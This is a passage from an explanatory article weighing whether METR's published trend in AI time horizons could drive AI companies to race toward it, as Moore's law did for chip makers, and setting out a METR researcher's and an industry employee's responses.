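The more worrying version of the objection compares METR's trend to Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and the prediction became a target. Carver Mead, who coined the name "Moore's law", said in a 1992 talk that the curve looks like a law of physics only in retrospect, and that for people in the industry it depends on human activity and on what they are allowed to believe. In 2000 Moore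 himself called it a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. He said chip companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up. If AI companies come to treat METR's doubling time this way, the chart will help to produce the progress it measures. This could happen even if they don't train their models on METR's tasks, as long as they believe their rivals will keep to the curve.

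The timing counts against the strongest form of this claim. METR's trend starts with GPT-2 in 2019, but METR first published the curve in March 2025, so nobody could have been aiming at it before then. Progress since then has been faster than the original trend, as the comparison with Moore's law would predict. But OpenAI's o3, one of the first models above the line, came out only weeks after the chart, too soon for the chart to have affected its training.

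Investors influence how fast AI improves because they decide how much computing power to pay for. Some defenders of METR argue that AI improves according to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and which don't depend on anyone's wishes. A scaling law can predict what a company will get for a given amount of computing power, but it doesn't determine that amount.

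A METR researcher, speaking only for himself, accepts that it is hard to draw attention to time horizons in a period of hype without creating some hype about them. But he argues that AI companies already believe AI could soon speed up its own development, and openly aim for this, while the public does not. In his view, publishing the trend lets the public learn what the companies already know, and the benefits far outweigh the harm from the hype.

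He also says that if the chart's main effect were to speed up AI, companies would ask METR how to make their models better at acting on their own, business customers would choose between models by their time horizons, and plans would leak in which a company aimed for a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. He had seen none of this. He considers Moore's law a poor comparison because chip makers could plan the next generation of chips in detail, which is much harder to do with a time horizon. An employee of a leading AI company agreed that outsiders exaggerate how much such companies care about benchmarks, since most of their customers have never heard of the benchmarks. The employee added that his company works on long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR.

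Both men have an interest in the answer, and companies could keep such plans secret. Still, the METR researcher's list is useful because evidence could prove him wrong. A single leaked plan with a time-horizon target would be stronger evidence than another investor's article citing the chart.

METR has taken some steps to make the chart less like a race. It chose not to colour the points by company or publish a ranking, and it keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the test. It could also publish less often, seek less publicity or make a worse benchmark. The researcher found none of these options appealing, though he thought that might change. They would disadvantage the public in particular, because AI companies can measure their models privately, while most voters and legislators depend on what others publish.
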